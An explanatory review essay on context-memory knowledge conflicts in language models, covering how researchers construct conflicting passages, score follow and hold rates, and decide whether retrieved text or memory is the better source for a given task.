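# When language models should trust retrieved text over memory, and when the reverse: how the right source depends on the task

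## The two sources of an answer and how a conflict between them is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next word well across a vast collection of documents, and in the process many facts end up in the weights. If the prompt contains only the question "Who directed *The Dark Knight*?", the model will usually answer "Christopher Nolan" without looking anything up. Researchers call the information a model can draw on in this way its parametric knowledge, or more plainly its memory.

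A model's memory goes out of date because its weights stay fixed after training, and it lacks private documents such as a company's files. Retrieval-augmented generation, introduced in 2020, makes up for this without retraining. A search system finds the passages in a document store that best match the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A user who pastes an article into a chat does the same thing by hand.

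The model now has two sources for one answer, and they can disagree. Suppose the search system returns a passage with the sentence "The director of *The Dark Knight* is Ridley Scott." The model can answer "Christopher Nolan" from memory or "Ridley Scott" from the passage. Researchers need to measure how often models give each answer before they can argue about which is right for which purpose. The result depends heavily on how they set up the disagreement and count the replies.

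### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), provides the standard classification. The film case is a context-memory conflict, in which text in the prompt contradicts what the model would answer unaided. In an inter-context conflict, passages in the prompt contradict each other, as when the search system returns one naming Nolan and another naming Scott. In an intra-memory conflict, the inconsistency is within the model's memory, as when it answers "Christopher Nolan" to "Who directed *The Dark Knight*?" but gives another name when the question is reworded.

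Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two main causes. Either the world has changed since training, or the passage contains misinformation, sometimes planted on purpose. To answer correctly, a model should trust the passage in the first case and its memory in the second. A film's director does not change after release, so a passage that credits Scott must be mistaken or deliberately false. A passage that names a new head of the studio may be reporting a change that happened after training.

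Conflicts between passages are a different problem, because a model can face one even when it has no memory of the subject. Many arise from questions on which people disagree, such as "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?", which *ConflictScore* (2026) cites from a dataset of contentious questions. Models often handle such disagreements badly. In a manual analysis of 160 responses, *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) found that models picked one answer and left out the other in 42% of cases, blended the answers into a vaguer one in 17%, and invented information to reconcile them in about 13%.

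*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes inconsistency within a model's memory mainly to contradictions in the training data. Experimenters have less control over this inconsistency because there is no passage to edit. It also complicates the study of context-memory conflict, where researchers assume that memory holds one answer for the passage to contradict.

### How researchers produce a conflict

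The oldest common method replaces the answer in a real passage with a different one. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) started with questions paired with passages that contained the answers. Software selected the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaced every occurrence of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. For example, an altered passage about the First World War said that the United States declared war on Taiwan. The method takes little effort, works on thousands of questions and changes only a few words, so any change in the model's answer must come from those words.

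The rest of the passage, however, still fits the old name. In an encyclopedia article on *The Dark Knight*, the swap would change each "Christopher Nolan" to "Ridley Scott" but leave the screenplay credit that the director shares with his brother, Jonathan Nolan. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that makes London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. A model that answers "Washington" may be answering from memory or using the clues left in the text. The swap also makes the text a little less grammatical. When Longpre and colleagues graded samples by hand, the name fitted its sentence in 84% of swapped passages, compared with 98% of the originals.

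Some experimenters replace the passage with a single false sentence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used sentences of the form "The director of [film] is [name]" and drew the wrong name at random from others of the same kind. This removes the leftover clues, but the name can still be implausible. For example, one sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

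To avoid the incoherence, Xie and colleagues had a language model write the false passage from scratch. They first asked the model under test for its answer and supporting background, then chose a contrary answer and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for it. For the film, that evidence might be a paragraph on how Scott came to the project, what the studio wanted from him and how critics received his direction. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checked that each passage supported its answer. In a hand check of 200 examples, this model was 99% accurate.

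Such a passage is more coherent than the swapped one, but it is also written to persuade and is full of invented evidence. One of the published examples moves the capital of the Kingdom of France to Néma, a town in Mauritania, and cites an official government website as proof. The length of a fluent passage may matter too. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, inserted a paragraph about plant cells, about as long as a typical fluent passage, between a false statement about a capital city and the question. In one model with 2.8 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same filler lowered the share. A difference in results between swapped names and fluent passages can therefore come from coherence, added evidence or length. To measure the effect of one, the experimenter has to hold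 the other two fixed.

A fluent passage that contradicts the model's memory can also be true. Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model got wrong unaided. On one of these, a model answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so following every passage gives right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others.

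The remaining approach is to collect real documents that disagree with the model. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, 2024) took six question sets with genuine passages, asked each question without the passage, and kept the items on which the model was wrong and the passage right. One model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the passage says cholera. Such a study would drop a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*, because models know the answer, but would keep one about an obscure film whose director the model misremembers.

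This is close to how people use retrieval when they trust their documents. But because the passage is always correct, the results cannot distinguish a model that follows passages from one that recognises correct answers. The remembered answers are always mistakes, and a mistake may be less firmly memorised than a famous fact. The filter also leaves each model with a different set of questions. It kept 54% of the Natural Questions dataset for the smallest Llama 2 model and 39% for the stronger Mixtral.

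Text retrieved from the open web is messier still. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and used Google and Bing to retrieve passages about them. Half of the passages took no clear position or contained too little information to settle the claim. Conflicts with memory were also less common than in constructed data. For one Llama model, 58% of the passages supporting a claim contradicted the verdict the model gave without them, compared with 97% in a dataset built from templates. Web passages are closer to what a deployed system would face, but their length, hedging, reliability and publication date all vary at once, so researchers can seldom tell why a model followed one source over the other.

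### Finding out what the model remembers

Whichever method supplies the passage, an experimenter must know what the model would have answered without it. The usual way to find out is a no-context probe, in which the experimenter asks the question without the passage and records the reply. If the model replies "Christopher Nolan", a passage naming Ridley Scott creates a conflict. If it replies "I don't know", the passage contradicts nothing, and a model that then answers "Ridley Scott" has only taken a false answer from the passage.

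Not every study runs this check. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, so the model may have found the answers in the text without being able to produce them from memory.

Skipping the probe can badly distort the result. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found that several small ones almost never named a book's author from memory when a false statement named someone else. Those models could not name a single author correctly even without the false statement, so their answers are not evidence that they trusted the prompt over memory.

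A single reply is weak evidence of what a model has in memory. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a candidate answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. A test based on one reply per question would count all of these as gaps in memory.

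The opposite error also occurs, when a model's answer doesn't reflect a settled memory. To guard against this, Xie and colleagues showed each model the text it had written to support its answer and asked the question again. On questions drawn mostly from Wikipedia-style facts, between 2% and 17% of answers changed, depending on the model, and they discarded those items.

Some probes instead ask the model to confirm an answer, with questions such as "Did Christopher Nolan direct *The Dark Knight*?" Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, warn that such yes/no questions invite agreement, because models tend to endorse whatever position the user states. In their own probe, they count an answer as remembered only if the model gives it under several wordings of the question and also rejects the alternative. They call the result a conservative lower bound on what the model believes.

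The direction of the yes/no distortion is less certain than its existence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, recast two-option questions about legal texts as yes/no questions for five models. In English the models moved towards "no", and mostly did so even when "no" meant agreement, as in "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The models were classifying clauses rather than recalling facts, so the finding does not refute the warning about agreement, but it does mean that experimenters cannot correct a yes/no probe by assuming it errs towards "yes".

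A strict probe, which requires the same answer under many wordings, excludes facts that the model recalls less consistently. For the facts that remain, the model is plausibly more likely to keep its answer when a passage contradicts it. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with the same passages and report different behaviour because one filtered more strictly.

### Counting the answers

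Each reply to a conflict item falls into one of three groups. The follow rate is the share of replies that give the passage's answer ("Ridley Scott"), and the hold rate is the share that give the model's remembered answer ("Christopher Nolan"). All other replies count as "neither", such as a third name, a refusal, or a reply that mentions both directors without choosing one.

Longpre and colleagues condensed the first two into one figure, the memorisation ratio:

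memorisation ratio = remembered answers ÷ (remembered answers + substituted answers)

A ratio of 1 means the model never gave the passage's answer, and 0 means it never gave its own. Later papers used the same formula, including *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), which applied it to systems that read many passages at once. But the ratio leaves out the "neither" group, and any weakness in the probe affects it too. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a very low ratio may come from questions whose original answer the model never knew.

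The memorisation ratio can omit a large share of answers. In the real-document study by Kortukov and colleagues, the smallest Llama 2 model kept its old answer on 1.6% of items on average and switched to the correct one on 77.0%, which gives a ratio of about 0.02. The ratio leaves out the other 21.3%, where the model gave neither answer. Jeripity Venkata reports "neither" rates between 0.7% and 5.9% for four models in one condition and 25.5% for the fifth, DeepSeek V3.

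Scoring rules create some of these cases. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 "other" replies to swapped passages and found that a fifth were the original or substituted answer in a slightly different form, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which their exact-match rule had rejected. Jeripity Venkata matched only strings of six characters or more, which excludes names like "Nolan", and concedes that this may miss short surnames. Xie and colleagues avoided the difficulty by making the model choose among its remembered answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain", but this task is less like ordinary use.

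A hold rate does not determine a follow rate, because some answers fall in the "neither" group. The table shows invented results from two studies of 100 conflict items each. Study A reports only that its model held on 47 items, and three different outcomes fit that report. Study B reports that its model followed the passage on 96 items.

| Invented result | Held | Followed | Neither | Memorisation ratio | Follow rate: B minus A |
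|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, no "neither" answers | 47 | 53 | 0 | 0.47 | 43 points |
| Study A, some "neither" answers | 47 | 33 | 20 | 0.59 | 63 points |
| Study A, many "neither" answers | 47 | 13 | 40 | 0.78 | 83 points |
| Study B | 3 | 96 | 1 | 0.03 | – |

Subtracting A's hold rate from B's follow rate gives 96 − 47 = 49 points in all three cases, which is not the true difference in any of them. Comparing study B with itself in the same way gives 96 − 3 = 93 points, when the difference should be zero.

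Jeripity Venkata makes this mistake in published work, comparing a 47% hold rate from the name-swap research with a 96% follow rate from the fluent-passage research and reporting a "49-percentage-point gap". If both figures are right, the follow rate in the name-swap research is at most 53%, so the follow rates differ by at least 43 points, and by more if any name-swap replies matched neither source.

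Converting both results to follow rates puts them on the same scale, but the rates still depend on which items were tested. Xu and colleagues caution that a ready-made conflict dataset suits only a model whose memory contains the contradicted answers, so each model needs its own selection of items. Two models that would behave identically on the same questions could have follow rates of 96% and 53% if the first were tested on facts it half remembers and the second on facts it has stored firmly.

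## The argument that the right source depends on the task

A follow rate shows which source a model used, but not whether it used the right one. A model that gives the passage's answer on 96 of 100 conflict items has done well if its users wanted summaries of those passages, but badly if they wanted true answers and half of the passages were false.

Sun and colleagues argue that context-memory conflict is "inherently task-dependent", because the same passage can help on one task and do harm on another. Most earlier experiments, they observe, asked questions about a passage and assumed that the model should answer from it. But tasks differ in how much outside knowledge they need. Copying a sentence out of a text needs almost none, while a literature review has to combine new papers with what the reviewer already knows.

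### Three separate claims

Sun and colleagues make three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The first is that the source a model should use depends on the task. The second is that models do favour different sources on different tasks. The third is that earlier studies reported opposite preferences because they used different tasks. On this last point, they write, "Task type explains prior findings that would otherwise appear inconsistent."

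The correctness claim, that the right source depends on the task, could be true even if models ignored the task. Suppose a model always copies the passage's answer, and the passage is an article that credits Ridley Scott with *The Dark Knight*. The model would be right to write "Ridley Scott" in a summary of the article, but wrong to give that name to someone who wanted to know who made the film. It should rely on the passage for the summary and on memory for the question, even though it uses the passage for both.

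Behaviour can also change while the right source stays the same. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a false statement about a country's capital before differently worded prompts, such as "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Switching between these two wordings changed the hold rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 95 points, although both ask for the same fact. If a company's documents were always accurate, the passage would be the right source for both summaries and factual questions. Models might still treat the two tasks differently, and then the behaviour claim would be true but the correctness claim false.

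The history claim could be true without either of the others. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the same false passages, and it follows the passage on 60% of items and its memory on 40%. One laboratory treats the test as reading comprehension and reports that the model wrongly ignores the text 40% of the time. The other treats it as a test of factual accuracy and reports that the model wrongly follows the text 60% of the time. The model behaved identically in both tests, so the laboratories disagree only because they counted different answers as correct. That would be true even if one of them had chosen the wrong standard.

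The correctness and behaviour claims together also do not establish the history claim, because the earlier studies may all have set the same kind of task. Jeripity Venkata agrees that the task can determine the right source, but he attributes the best-known disagreement, between Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, to the coherence of the false passages they used. Both studies asked factual questions.

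### Three standards of correctness

A task can affect the choice of source either by determining what counts as a correct answer or by changing only how likely each source is to supply one.

In a passage-defined task, such as summarising a news article or finding the notice period in a lease, the correct answer is whatever the passage says. If the lease gives two months, "two months" is correct even if the model remembers that local law requires three. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) applies this standard strictly. When a passage contains too little information to answer a question, the model should decline, and answering from memory counts as a fault, called "internal knowledge leakage", even if the answer is true.

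In a memory-defined task, which is less common, the correct answer is the model's own belief, even if that belief is false. For example, a user might paste in a colleague's estimate of a building's height and ask the model to guess as if it had not seen the estimate, so that the user has two separate opinions. Or a teacher preparing a lesson on AI mistakes might paste in a textbook page and ask what the model would have answered without it. If the model uses the textbook to correct its answer without saying so, it fails the task, even though the answer is more accurate.

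In a fact-defined task, the correct answer is the true one, whichever source supplies it. For example, a person might ask what the maximum daily dose of a medicine is, or whether the claim in a forwarded message is true.

Questions about two films show how the standards differ. The model's memory is right and the retrieved passage is wrong about who directed *The Dark Knight*, while the passage is right about who produced *The Cardinal* and memory is wrong.

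| Kind of task | Correct answer for *The Dark Knight* | Correct answer for *The Cardinal* |
|---|---|---|
| Passage-defined | Ridley Scott (passage) | Otto Preminger (passage) |
| Memory-defined | Christopher Nolan (memory) | Martin Ransohoff (memory) |
| Fact-defined | Christopher Nolan (memory) | Otto Preminger (passage) |

The right source differs between the films only in the fact-defined row. For passage-defined and memory-defined tasks, recognising the type of task is enough to determine which source to use, but for a fact-defined task the model must also judge which source is more likely to be right.

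Two users can ask the same question and want it answered from different sources. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical fact-checking, where one user wants answers drawn only from peer-reviewed studies and another relies on the model's own knowledge. Its test therefore scores the same question differently depending on what the user asked for. The paper also cites compliance work, creative writing and hypothetical scenarios, in which a user may want the model to accept statements that are false in the real world. A user may also want both the passage's answer and the model's.

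### A rule for fact-defined tasks

When the goal is a true answer, choosing a source is a problem in probability. For a question with one true answer, let *p* be the probability that the model's memory is right and *q* the probability that the passage is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the probability of a mistake in the other.

If the two sources disagree, at most one of them is right. The two cases in which exactly one is right have these probabilities:

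memory right, passage wrong = *p*(1 − *q*) = *p* − *pq*

passage right, memory wrong = *q*(1 − *p*) = *q* − *pq*

Both expressions subtract the same quantity, *pq*, so memory is better when *p* is greater than *q*, and the passage is better when *q* is greater.

The table gives two examples, a familiar fact and a recent event, with equally reliable passages. The model usually remembers the familiar fact correctly. The recent event happened after the model's training ended, so the model's memory is almost always out of date.

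| Outcome | Familiar fact (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.7) | Recent event (*p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 0.035 |
| Only memory right | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| Only passage right | 0.14 | 0.665 |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0.285 |

Memory is the better source for the familiar fact, by 0.24 to 0.14, and the passage is better for the recent event, by 0.665 to 0.015. Fouilhé and colleagues mention a real case of the second kind. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina in memory as the men's football champions, and a passage reporting Spain's victory in that final should override this. The subject of the question changes only the reliability of memory, not the standard of correctness.

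The better source may still be wrong in most disagreements. If two wrong answers always differ, disagreements about the familiar fact have a total probability of 0.44, and memory is right in 0.24 ÷ 0.44, or 55%, of them. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, memory is still the better source, but it is right in only 43% of disagreements. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) scores a right answer as +1, a wrong answer as −1 and a refusal as 0. Under that scoring, a model should answer only if its best candidate has more than a 50% chance of being right, so it should decline at 43%.

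#### When the errors are not independent

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a search system may return web pages from which the model learned. Without it, let *r* be the probability that both sources are right. Only memory is then right with probability *p* − *r*, and only the passage with probability *q* − *r*. The more reliable source is still the better choice, because the same amount is subtracted from both, but the odds change. For the familiar fact, independence gives *r* = 0.56 and odds of 12 to 7 in favour of memory. If the sources tend to be right and wrong together, so that *r* = 0.68, only memory is right with probability 0.12 and only the passage with probability 0.02, which raises the odds to 6 to 1.

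The probability that both are wrong also rises, from 0.06 to 0.18. If both make the same mistake, they don't conflict, and nothing warns the user. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) illustrates the danger with a faulty calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. If 137 is also a mistake the model was inclined to make, the calculator reinforces it. In the paper's experiments, a source that repeated a model's typical errors lowered the model's accuracy more than one that made as many errors at random.

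Pham Van and Tran give a more general rule that needs no assumption of independence, because it starts from how earlier conflicts turned out. In words, the odds that the passage and not the memory is right are the product of two ratios:

prior odds = how often the passage is right in conflicts ÷ how often memory is right in conflicts

strength of the evidence = how likely the evidence is if the passage is right ÷ how likely it is if memory is right

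Evidence about a particular passage can outweigh a general preference for memory on familiar facts. For the familiar fact with independent errors, the prior odds that the passage is right rather than memory are 7 to 12. Suppose the passage comes from an official register, and such a source is three times as likely to be involved in conflicts where the passage is right as in conflicts where memory is right. The odds become 21 to 12 in favour of the passage.

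The amount of disagreement between a passage and a model's memory shows that they conflict, but not which one is right. A method called AdaCAD pushes a model more strongly towards the passage the more the passage changes the model's next-word predictions. Pham Van and Tran measured this change in a Llama model reading false information. It averaged 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when its memory was wrong, a difference within the margin of error. Given false passages about facts it knew, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD. Without AdaCAD, it answered wrongly 20% of the time and mostly declined to answer.

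The rule also explains why a permanent preference for one source fails. With the same scoring, a model whose memory is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per question if it always answers from memory. If it always follows the passage, it averages 0.4 points when passages are right 70% of the time and 0.9 points when they are right 95% of the time. Either policy is therefore a bad choice for one of these two collections of documents.

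### How well models choose the more reliable source

Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p* before the true answer is available. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that the popularity of a question's subject can provide one. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions on people, films and other subjects, and measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. GPT-3, the strongest model they tested, answered 35% of all the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

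Adding a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia to each question changed GPT-3's answers from wrong to right on 17% of all questions and from right to wrong on 10%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of the cases where it hurt. Retrieving only when it helped would have raised the gain to 17 points.

Mallen and colleagues approached this ideal with a simple popularity threshold, retrieving text for questions about unpopular subjects and otherwise relying on the model. Their best version, which used background text written by the model for popular subjects, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Popularity may be a less useful guide for newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether models hold more firmly to facts about well-known countries.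 The effect was clear in 17 of 31 models but absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. One explanation they offer is that models trained on far more text store even obscure facts firmly.

#### *ClashEval*: the size of the error and the model's confidence

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested whether models could tell which source was right. For each of 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, they took a document containing the answer and altered that answer by different amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made slight, significant or comical changes to names, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

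The test included some questions where only the model's memory was right and others where only the document was right. If every document had been false, a model could have gotten a perfect score by ignoring them all. The table shows the results for two of the six models, both replaced long ago.

| Model | Only memory right: held | Only memory right: followed | Only document right: followed |
|---|---|---|---|
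| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Both models accepted true documents about equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as the other model did. The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, exactly half the 60.8% rate at which it accepted false documents. The lower figure appears to average the same errors over all questions, including those on which the document was right.

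The models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth, and less often when they had given their own answer with high probability. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the follow rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Both tendencies are in the direction the rule requires, but they were too weak to stop GPT-4o from adopting most of the false answers.

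A simple correction did better. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with and without the document, ranked its confidence in each against other answers of the same kind, and used the one that ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but when the document was right, the model kept a wrong answer from memory about four times as often as before.

*ClashEval* by design contains far more errors than a normal document collection, so these figures do not show that GPT-4o relied too heavily on retrieved text for ordinary use. If passages are right 99% of the time, a model that nearly always follows them will rarely be wrong. The prompt alone gives a model little indication of how reliable the collection is.

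#### Situated faithfulness

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, proposed a single measure for this ability. A model has situated faithfulness if it answers correctly whether or not the passage is right. They gave each question once with a true passage and once with a false one, then averaged the two accuracies:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true passages + accuracy with false passages) ÷ 2

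Even an ideal model can't always score 100%. It could answer every question that comes with a true passage, but when the passage is false, it can answer only what it already knows. Its highest possible score is therefore (1 + accuracy without a passage) ÷ 2.

Without passages, GPT-4o answered 70.8% of the questions correctly across six question sets, so its highest possible score was 85.4%. With passages in an ordinary prompt, it scored 53.9%, so it would have done better to ignore them all. One of the sets used mistaken posts that people had written on Reddit, and GPT-4o's accuracy with false passages on that set was only 12.5%.

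Huang and colleagues tried two ways of using the model's confidence. In the rule-based approach, software kept the model's own answer if its confidence exceeded a threshold and otherwise used the passage's answer. In the self-guided approach, the researchers warned the model in the prompt that the passage might be wrong and left the judgement to it. The self-guided approach worked better for GPT-4o, raising its score by 24.2 points to about 78%. But for the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the rule-based approach worked better until the researchers trained that model to compare its confidence in the two sources.

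Part of GPT-4o's improvement may come from the prompt. The ordinary prompt told the model to use the passage, which made the task close to one where the passage defines the right answer, but the scoring rewarded only true answers. The self-guided prompt removed that mismatch. Even confidence that is accurate on average has limits as a guide. Huang and colleagues note that a model that reports 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to keep.

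Situated faithfulness also assumes that half of all passages are false. Kawada and Kellis provide a formula for other proportions. It gives the reliability a source needs before consulting it improves a model's accuracy:

break-even reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong answer supplied) ÷ (accuracy with a right answer supplied − accuracy with a wrong answer supplied)

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 70.8% accuracy without passages, 92.6% with true passages and 15.2% with false ones, so passages had to be right at least 72% of the time to help it. Llama 3 8B averaged 47.4%, 91.8% and 10.2%, so its threshold was 46%. A collection that is right 60% of the time would raise the Llama model's accuracy from 47% to 59% and lower GPT-4o's from 71% to 62%. The right policy for a document collection therefore depends on the model using it. Kawada and Kellis observed the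 same pattern directly in twelve newer models, where identical evidence helped the weaker models and harmed the stronger ones.

#### Evidence from 2026

Newer models still give their memory too little weight. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's initial preference survived when a user or a tool proposed another answer. A model that reasons correctly would keep that preference at its full weight of 1 and add the new evidence to it. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.5, initial odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an answer shrink to 10 to 1 before the model adds the new evidence. In one set of logic problems, even when models correctly rejected a proposed answer after being asked to check it, they went on to adopt it at least 93% of the time.

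Pham Van and Tran found a similar weakness with questions about facts from the database Wikidata. They kept each question the same but supplied either correct or altered versions of the relevant facts. On questions it could answer unaided, a Qwen3.5 model was right only 8.2% of the time after reading altered facts. When the researchers first had the model write down what it knew about those facts, and then used those notes to produce the answer, the figure rose to 67.0%.

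They also compared thirteen existing methods for handling conflicts, scoring each by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied facts, or let the model choose, scored between 64 and 72 on correct facts and between −57 and −74 on altered ones. Two memory-first methods avoided those losses but scored only 40 and 1 on correct facts. The researchers' own system, which needs someone to estimate how often the supplied facts are right, beat the best alternative by up to 26 points when that estimate was accurate. The advantage disappeared on questions the model could not answer from memory. Both 2026 studies used openly available models, so their results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

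### Whether "task" is only a name for reliability and instructions

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the task itself matters. In the worked example, the passage was the better source for the recent event because *p* fell from 0.8 to 0.05. Anyone who knew both probabilities could choose the source without knowing what kind of question it was. Summaries and second opinions seem to differ only because the user has told the model which source to use. On this view, the right source depends only on reliability and instructions, and "task" is a convenient label for the two together.

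The objection is largely correct for fact-defined tasks. In these tasks, the kind of question matters only as a clue to reliability. For example, a question about last week's news suggests that the model's memory is out of date. The model would not need this clue if it knew *p* and *q* for the individual question, but it seldom does.

Passage-defined tasks do not fit this account. Suppose the model is certain that Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* and that an article crediting Scott is wrong, so that *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. Under the reliability rule, the model should use its memory. Yet a summary that silently replaces Scott's name with Nolan's misreports the article and would mislead an editor checking the article for errors. Similarly, an accurate summary of a novel set in an invented country, or of a letter that a historian knows to be forged, may contain no true statements about the world.

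The sceptic could answer that reliability still decides which source to use, as long as it is measured against the right question. A summary answers the question "What does the article claim?", and the article is perfectly reliable about its own contents, so *q* = 1 and the rule selects the passage. This reply works, but it still depends on the task, because no one can assign a value to *q* without first using the task to decide whether the correct answer is the name printed in the article or the name of the person who made the film.

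Instructions also cannot replace the task as the basis for choosing a source. "Summarise this article" does not specify which source to follow when the article and the model's memory disagree, yet it makes the article the standard of correctness. An instruction can also conflict with the user's purpose. A pharmacy's software might instruct a model to answer from the retrieved leaflet, while the customer wants to know the safe dose. If the leaflet misprints the dose, a model that follows that instruction gives the customer a wrong and possibly dangerous answer.

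The objection is stronger against the behaviour claim. Jeripity Venkata reversed which source most of his models used by changing only the instruction, keeping the question and the false statement the same. This shows that models respond to being told which source to use, but not that they would work out the right one from the task alone.

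## Early studies that found opposite preferences

The dispute over source preference began with two papers. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues reported that models often ignored a passage and repeated what they had learned in training. In 2023, Xie and colleagues reported that models readily gave up their own answers for those in a passage.

### Name swaps and specially trained readers

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a language model that Google released in 2019, rather than a general-purpose chatbot. They first trained it further on one of two question sets: Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, or NewsQA, which covers news articles. During this training, the model read one retrieved passage with each question. At test time, it read either the correct passage or a copy in which another name replaced the answer.

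The model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer on up to 20% of the passages with swapped answers, and the one trained on NewsQA did so on up to 75%. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the passage's new answer more than half the time, and the NewsQA model gave it much less often. Many of the remaining replies matched neither answer.

Most of the answers these models gave from memory came from the extra training. For the Natural Questions model, the memorisation ratio was 0.295 on questions from that training, 0.271 on new questions whose answers had appeared in it, and only 0.015 on new questions whose answers had not. If a passage credited Ridley Scott, a model whose extra training included the answer "Christopher Nolan" might still give Nolan's name, but a model whose extra training did not include that answer almost never would.

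Models relied more on memory when they were trained on poorly matched passages, which often lacked the answer, and hardly relied on it when the training passages always contained the answer. Larger models also relied more on memory. The ratio on familiar answers rose from below 0.15 at 60 million parameters to at least 0.5 at 11 billion.

Longpre and colleagues largely removed the behaviour by adding swapped passages to the training set. The ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 0.271 to 0.019, and accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7 points. Their result therefore applies to models that had learned to answer from unreliable passages and may not hold for language models in general.

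### Fluent passages and general-purpose models

Xie and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, without training any of them for the task. They gave each model both kinds of contrary passage. When a passage had swapped names, the models often kept their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When the passage was fluent and written from scratch, the same models nearly always gave its answer.

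The researchers read 50 of the exceptions and found an ordinary explanation for 34. In some, the passage was ambiguous or contradicted common sense (one claimed that snow is black). In others, the question gave the answer away, as in "What sport does EuroBasket 1953 play?"

This comparison is the best evidence on the dispute because the models, questions and scoring stayed the same while the passage changed. It shows that how an experimenter writes the passage can reverse the result. Coherence may not be the only cause, since the fluent passages also contained invented evidence.

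The incoherence of the passages also does not fully explain the 2021 result, because models differ in how often they keep their original answers when given such passages. Kortukov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 models the same kind of swapped passages and found that these models kept their original answers less often than the 2021 models had.

### Checking the 47% and 96% figures

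Jeripity Venkata compares one study in which models held to memory 47% of the time with another in which they followed the retrieved text 96% of the time, as part of his case that early studies fell into different "regimes", or situations governed by different factors. Neither figure is a fair summary of its paper.

The 47% is probably a follow rate, the share of items on which the model gave the substituted answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* reprints one result from Longpre and colleagues in which that share was 47%, while the model gave the original answer on 17% of items and neither answer on 36%. The memorisation ratio is 17 ÷ (17 + 47), or 0.27, which matches the figure for new questions with familiar answers. The 47% appears to describe one model on one group of questions, but Jeripity Venkata presents it as a result across seven models.

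The 96% figure rests on narrower evidence than the summary suggests. The closest match in Xie and colleagues' tables is for ChatGPT, which followed the retrieved text about 96% of the time when it read two contrary passages, rather than one, on questions from Mallen and colleagues' PopQA set. In the same condition, the eight models' memorisation ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 on PopQA and from 0.03 to 0.45 on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, had the highest ratio on StrategyQA.

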